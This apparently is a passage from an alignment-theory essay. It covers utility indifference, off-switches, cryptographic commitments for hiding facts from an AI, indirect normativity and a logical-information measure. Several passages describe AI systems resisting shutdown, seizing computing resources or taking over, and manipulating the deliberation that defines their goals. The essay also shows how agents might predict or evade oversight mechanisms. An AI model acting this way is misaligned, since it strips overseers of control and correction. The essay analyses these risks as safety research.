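Calculating X can't change this agent's decision, so the value of computation is zero and the agent has no motive to do the calculation, however little computation it takes. If it happens to learn the answer, that does no harm. An updateless policy would make the same choice if it couldn't use the result, but here the designer doesn't have to find a good prior for everything else the agent might think about.

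*Utility vs Probability* explains why changing utilities can stand in for changing beliefs. If an AI can't affect X, doubling its utilities in the worlds where X is true leads to the same choices as doubling the odds it gives X. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove an extreme case, which they call *effective disbelief*. An agent whose reward is the same constant whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, since losing the bet can't reduce its reward. It behaves as if heads were impossible, even though it knows the coin can land heads.

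But multiplying utilities works only while the agent is uncertain. To keep X at an effective weight of ½, the designer has to multiply the utilities in the true case by 50 when the agent gives X a probability of 1%, and by 500,000 when it gives X one chance in a million, but no multiplier is large enough when the probability is zero. Effective disbelief fails similarly, because an agent that knows the coin landed heads gets the same constant from every action and has no reason to prefer one. The constants in the frozen version have to *replace* the agent's probabilities.

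The designer also has to know the act's payoff in the logically impossible case. This is easy when a contract sets the payoffs at 12 and −10. When the payoff depends on what the world would be like if a digit of pi were different, working it out is as hard as Omega's prediction about an agent that had computed the opposite parity.

It also matters whether the agent can influence X. Suppose worlds with X and worlds without it are each worth 10 to the agent. If the designer raises the value of worlds with X to 20, an agent that can bring X about now wants to. No agent can change a digit of pi, so logical facts are safer to reweight than human decisions.

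A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* asked how altering an AI's utilities could be safer than giving it false beliefs if both lead to the same behaviour. The post's author admitted to preferring utilities largely because earlier proposals involving false beliefs had all seemed to fail. A better reason, given later in the discussion, is that changing one probability requires changing many related ones to keep them consistent, whereas changing the utility function leaves the agent's beliefs alone. This is a real practical advantage, but it doesn't make the resulting behaviour any safer.

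An agent with frozen weights is also easy to exploit. Someone who knows that X is false can offer it the act a hundred times, and it will lose 1,000. The designer should therefore freeze the weights only for decisions that require it and limit how often those decisions come up.

Freezing doesn't preserve the robot's incentive to let the human decide whether to switch it off. With equal weights, the robot's action is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 whenever it happens, so letting the human decide is also worth 0, and the robot has no reason to ask. The designer could apply the weights to the human's answer as well, so that the robot considers a human who allows the action if it is good and prevents it if it is bad. Deferring is then worth 5 again, but as before, a robot with a fallible human would rather calculate U itself if that takes little enough computation.

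### Events that have not happened yet

Armstrong himself chose a quantum measurement for X. On the standard account of quantum mechanics, complete knowledge of the apparatus gives only the probabilities of the outcomes, so an agent can't find the result by thinking harder. The probability also stays constant until the measurement, so the formula for indifference never divides by zero.

An ordinary coin toss is a weaker substitute, because an agent that could measure the throw precisely might calculate how the coin will land. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues used a machine that tosses a coin so regularly that it always lands the same way up. Armstrong accepts a coin only as a second choice, and only in a chaotic environment, where tiny differences in the air or the throw have large effects.

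In Omega's wager, a measurement scheduled for next week can fully replace the digit of pi. The agent decides today, and a larger computer doesn't help it predict the result. The paperclip and staples maximizers could also make their bargain before a measurement determined which of them would control the universe. In both cases, an agent may want to back out once it sees the result, so its designer still has to make its decision binding.

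For an off switch that depends on what people value, the designer can't replace U with a measurement, because a random result carries no information about whether the robot's action is good. Armstrong's explosives have a related limitation. If a quantum event triggers them, the AI can't predict the trigger, but people can't choose when it happens either. A button gives people control, but the AI may be able to predict or influence the press.

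### Missing information and hard calculations

Sometimes the designer has to fix X before the agent decides, perhaps because other preparations depend on it. The designer then has to keep the result secret. Cryptographic secrecy can be based on missing information or on hard calculations, but only the first kind is safe from an agent with unlimited computing power.

The simplest example of the first kind is the *one-time pad*. The designer tosses a coin to get a key k, which is 0 or 1, and gives the agent c, which is 0 if k equals the secret bit b and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent sees that c is 1, either b is 1 and k is 0, or b is 0 and k is 1. Each value of b is as likely as it was before, so the agent learns nothing about b from c. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that this method gives perfect secrecy, and that any such method needs a random key at least as long as the message.

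Ordinary encryption uses a short key for a long message. If someone encrypts a thousand letters of English with a 128-bit key, almost certainly only one key turns the result back into readable text. An agent that tried all the keys would recognise the right one, so the encrypted text determines the message, which stays secret only because finding it takes so much computation. If a one-bit message is encrypted with a one-time pad, the agent can also try both keys, but it gets two equally plausible answers.

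The agent may want proof that the designer has fixed b and won't change it later. A *commitment scheme* is the digital equivalent of putting b in a sealed envelope. The committer sends a message c, and later opens it by revealing b and the random number r used to make c. The scheme is *hiding* if the receiver can't learn b from c, and *binding* if the committer can't open c as the opposite bit.

No such scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Perfect hiding means that c is equally likely to come from 0 or 1. So if some random number produces c from 0, some random number must also produce it from 1. A committer with unlimited computing power can find both and later claim to have committed to either bit. Perfect binding means that no c can come from both bits. A receiver with unlimited computing power can then find b by trying every combination of bit and random number until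 one gives c. Dominic Mayers, and independently Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau, showed in 1997 that sending quantum states instead of ordinary messages doesn't remove this limit.

A scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991 hides the committed value perfectly. In a version with tiny numbers, the committer commits to a bit b by picking r at random from 0 to 10 and sending the remainder of 2^b × 3^r after division by 23. If b is 0 and r is 4, the remainder of 81 is 12. If b is 1 and r is 8, then 2 × 6,561 = 13,122 also leaves 12. The receiver can't tell which happened, however long it calculates. With large enough numbers, nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair of b and r that gives the same remainder on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could find one, so the commitment would no longer be binding, but b would stay secret.

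One can also build the opposite kind of commitment from the hard-core bits discussed earlier in connection with guessing. The committer picks x, sends f(x) for a one-way permutation f, and hides b using the hard-core bit of x as the key. Since f(x) determines x, the committer can't change b, but an agent that can invert f can find b.

| How the designer hides the bit | Can unlimited computing reveal it? | How else the agent might learn it |
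|---|---|---|
| Distant digit of pi | Yes | Reading someone else's result |
| Perfectly binding commitment | Yes | Finding the committer's random number |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | No | Finding the committer's random number |
| One-time pad | No | Finding the key |
| Future quantum measurement | No | Waiting for the result |

If the agent gaining computing power is the receiver, the designer should choose a perfectly hiding commitment. The agent can then check for cheating, and the scheme depends only on the designer being unable to do a hard calculation. The binding has to last only until the designer opens the commitment, because a better computer can't help the designer cheat after that. If the commitment were perfectly binding instead, the agent could keep a copy and attack it for as long as the secret matters.

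The arrangement works less well with a committer like Omega. An agent has little reason to trust a binding that depends on Omega being bad at calculations. If two growing AIs exchange commitments, one has to rely on the other's limits.

### A goal that nobody can finish calculating

An agent that works out the answer can also be doing what its designer wants. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of describing the values directly. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) proposes a precise version. It starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain and places that brain in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and as much time as it needs. The AI's goal is whatever the person eventually settles on.

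*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but much harder to find exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate it very well without counting, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers in that range is prime. An AI would similarly try to form reasonable beliefs about the person's conclusions without simulating centuries of thought.

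Suppose the AI is considering a project that, by the standard in its goal, is worth 10 with probability 90% and −1,000 with probability 10%. Its expected value is −91, so the AI leaves it alone. After more calculation, the AI becomes 99.9% sure that the project is good, the expected value rises to 8.99, and it goes ahead. Its ignorance made it cautious, and the calculation let it do something useful. More computing power helps the agent reach its target here, whereas with a hidden variable it would bring the agent closer to the answer it shouldn't have.

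Later writers have made similar proposals. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person who can question a perfect imitation of herself, which can question another imitation, and so on. Christiano considered this his best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment". Leake and Persson stated another proposal, QACI, mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends such goals against the complaint that no machine could compute them. It argues that the definition only has to point to human values, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will work out what they are.

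This reply applies best to an AI that is already powerful, but the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation* is more concerned with a weak one. Christiano hoped that any AI able to reason as well as people could infer, as we can, that the simulated person would disapprove of torture. A commenter answered by replacing the brain scan in the definition with its cryptographic hash. The definition would still pick out the same brain, since a long enough search would recover the scan. We would still expect the person to condemn torture, but the AI couldn't learn this from the definition without breaking the hash.

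A defender suggested that the AI could study people or ask them. The commenter wondered what it would ask, and how people could answer in terms that the AI could connect with its formal goal. A calculation that is too hard is therefore a danger for this design, because the AI may be able to do harm well before it can know that its goal forbids that harm.

The AI can also reduce its uncertainty by getting more computers. One commenter feared that it might "eat the universe" to calculate its goal, and another coined "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system that ends up with good values after a destructive start. A more optimistic reply was that an AI clever enough to see the benefit of taking over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That may be right, but it assumes the AI's understanding of its goal keeps up with its power. Nothing in the design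 ensures this, and an AI that trusts its own calculation of the goal has no reason to let people stop it.

Even if an AI calculated the answer perfectly, any mistakes in the definition would carry over into the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that the designer has to decide, for instance, whether the simulated person gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, but the capacity for it may also be part of why they sympathize with others. The designer also has to choose whose brain to use and how long to run the simulation, and any of these choices might change the outcome. If the resulting goal is slightly wrong, a powerful AI that pursues it may produce a world very different from the one people wanted.

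The person might not think well in these conditions, either. Someone alone with an infinitely powerful computer could become resentful, retreat into pleasure, or put off the problem forever. Christiano replied that the person would probably start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. Another commenter thought it was too much to expect one person to build a society of simulated minds and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. The simulated people might also conclude that their values are partly selfish and tell the AI to look after them instead of us.

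More computing power inside the simulation can make matters worse. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argues that an unrestricted search through all possible futures would eventually find some that look wonderful but are terrible. Anyone who inspected one of these futures closely would be fooled.

The AI might also influence the deliberations that define its goal. It can't send the simulated person a message, but the person may try to predict what the AI would do under different definitions of its goal. If so, how the AI makes decisions affects what the person concludes, and an AI could favour decisions that lead the person to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. The first reply was that the simulated process should take no input and avoid reasoning about the AI. This precaution is sensible at first, but Christiano expected the simulated people to drop it once they knew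 enough, because modelling the AI would help them control it.

*an argument against indirect normativity* reports another objection, which Christiano agreed was serious. The post doesn't give the details, but the discussion suggests that the objection involves threats from distant agents that the AI or the simulated people would know about only by reasoning.

An approximate answer may not solve these problems. *My plan for solving value loading is* notes that predicting very long deliberation exactly may be infeasible, and that it is hard to say what counts as a valid approximation without first specifying the goal some other way. We know how close an estimate of the number of primes is because we have a theorem about its error, but nobody has a comparable theorem for estimates of what a person would conclude after a thousand years of thought.

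Indirect normativity passes the test in the sense that more computing power brings the AI closer to the result of the calculation. That is an improvement only if the calculation is the right one, and the AI's growth does not correct a wrong one.

### Measuring what one calculation tells about another

TsviBT hoped to use logical uncertainty to measure how informative the result of one calculation is about another. A program that predicts the results of calculations starts with a store K of known results and assigns probabilities to the possible outputs of a calculation Y. It assigns them again after the result of another calculation is added to K. The more the probabilities change, the more informative the added result is about Y. The drop in *entropy*, which is 1 bit for an even chance between two outputs and 0 for certainty, can measure this change.

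In TsviBT's earlier example, where Z is 1 when exactly one of Y₁ and Y₂ outputs 1, learning Y₂ raised the predictor's confidence in Z from 0.5 to 0.8. The entropy falls from 1 bit to

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits,

so Y₂ provides about 0.28 bits of information about Z, where ordinary probability theory gives zero.

The measure depends partly on how much time the predictor gets for each question. Once the predictor knows Y₂, the value of Z determines Y₁, so 0.8 for Z ought to mean 0.8 for Y₁. Yet TsviBT keeps the probability of Y₁ at 0.5. The difference comes from assuming that the predictor gets, say, one hour for a question about a single calculation and two hours for a question about Z, which contains both. When it already knows Y₂, it can spend both of Z's hours on Y₁.

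The main use TsviBT had in mind was finding matching parts in different models of the world. An AI might have one model in which a chair is a collection of particles and another in which it is a wire frame. A predictor that learns from the first model what happens when the chair tips by 60 degrees can better predict the same event in the second, which would be evidence that the two parts represent the same thing. An AI that replaced classical physics with quantum mechanics could then find the part of its new model that corresponds to a happy person in the old one, and keep valuing it.

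The measure could also help people understand an AI's decisions by identifying which part of its models led to a choice. Another suggestion was for an overseer to block any calculation that was very informative about a simulated human, so that the AI wouldn't create suffering minds while thinking. TsviBT noted that the overseer might itself create such minds while checking. It would also miss minds unlike the human it used for comparison.

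These uses require the predictor to be ignorant, so growing computing power is a serious problem for them. A predictor that can compute Z is already certain of it, so learning Y₂ changes nothing and the measure is zero. Suppose Y₁ and Y₂ each take ten hours to compute, and two hours of work have the effect that TsviBT describes.

| Time for the question about Z | Confidence in Z before learning Y₂ | Confidence afterwards | Information from Y₂ |
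|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 bits |
| 10 hours | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 20 hours | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The relationship between Y₂ and Z is the same in every row. With ten hours, the predictor can finish one calculation but not both, so learning Y₂ lets it determine Z. With twenty hours, it can finish both and doesn't need to be told Y₂. Two models of a chair would likewise appear unrelated to a predictor that could simulate both.

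Because the predictor is a separate tool, a designer could limit its computing time while the agent grows. But a limited predictor may not be able to handle the agent's larger models, and giving it more time for them may let it compute the answer directly. The choice of limit also affects which calculations appear related. TsviBT had some hope that this choice would matter less in large cases, but the scheme seems to need a standard account of prediction under logical uncertainty, and nobody has one.

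The parts are also hard to find. TsviBT doubted that programs generally divide into pieces with separate functions, and tried defining a part as a small set of bits from the record of a program's run. But the number of possible sets is vast, and the instructions for locating a chair among the bits may be so long that answering questions about the chair directly would be easier for the predictor than recognising it.

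The instructions could also give away the answer. A program that is supposed to point to a chair could instead calculate the answer to the question about Y, then select bits from an unrelated model that spell it out. TsviBT considered showing the predictor only the values of the bits, without the program that chose them. That works only if the predictor doesn't account for why it was shown those bits, and a good predictor probably should.

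Even if the scheme found matching structures, somebody would still have to supply examples of the things people value, and TsviBT thought supplying them was most of the problem. He concluded that the proposal doesn't work as stated, and that it would probably be better to avoid needing such a measure, for example by building a reasoning system whose parts people can understand from the start.
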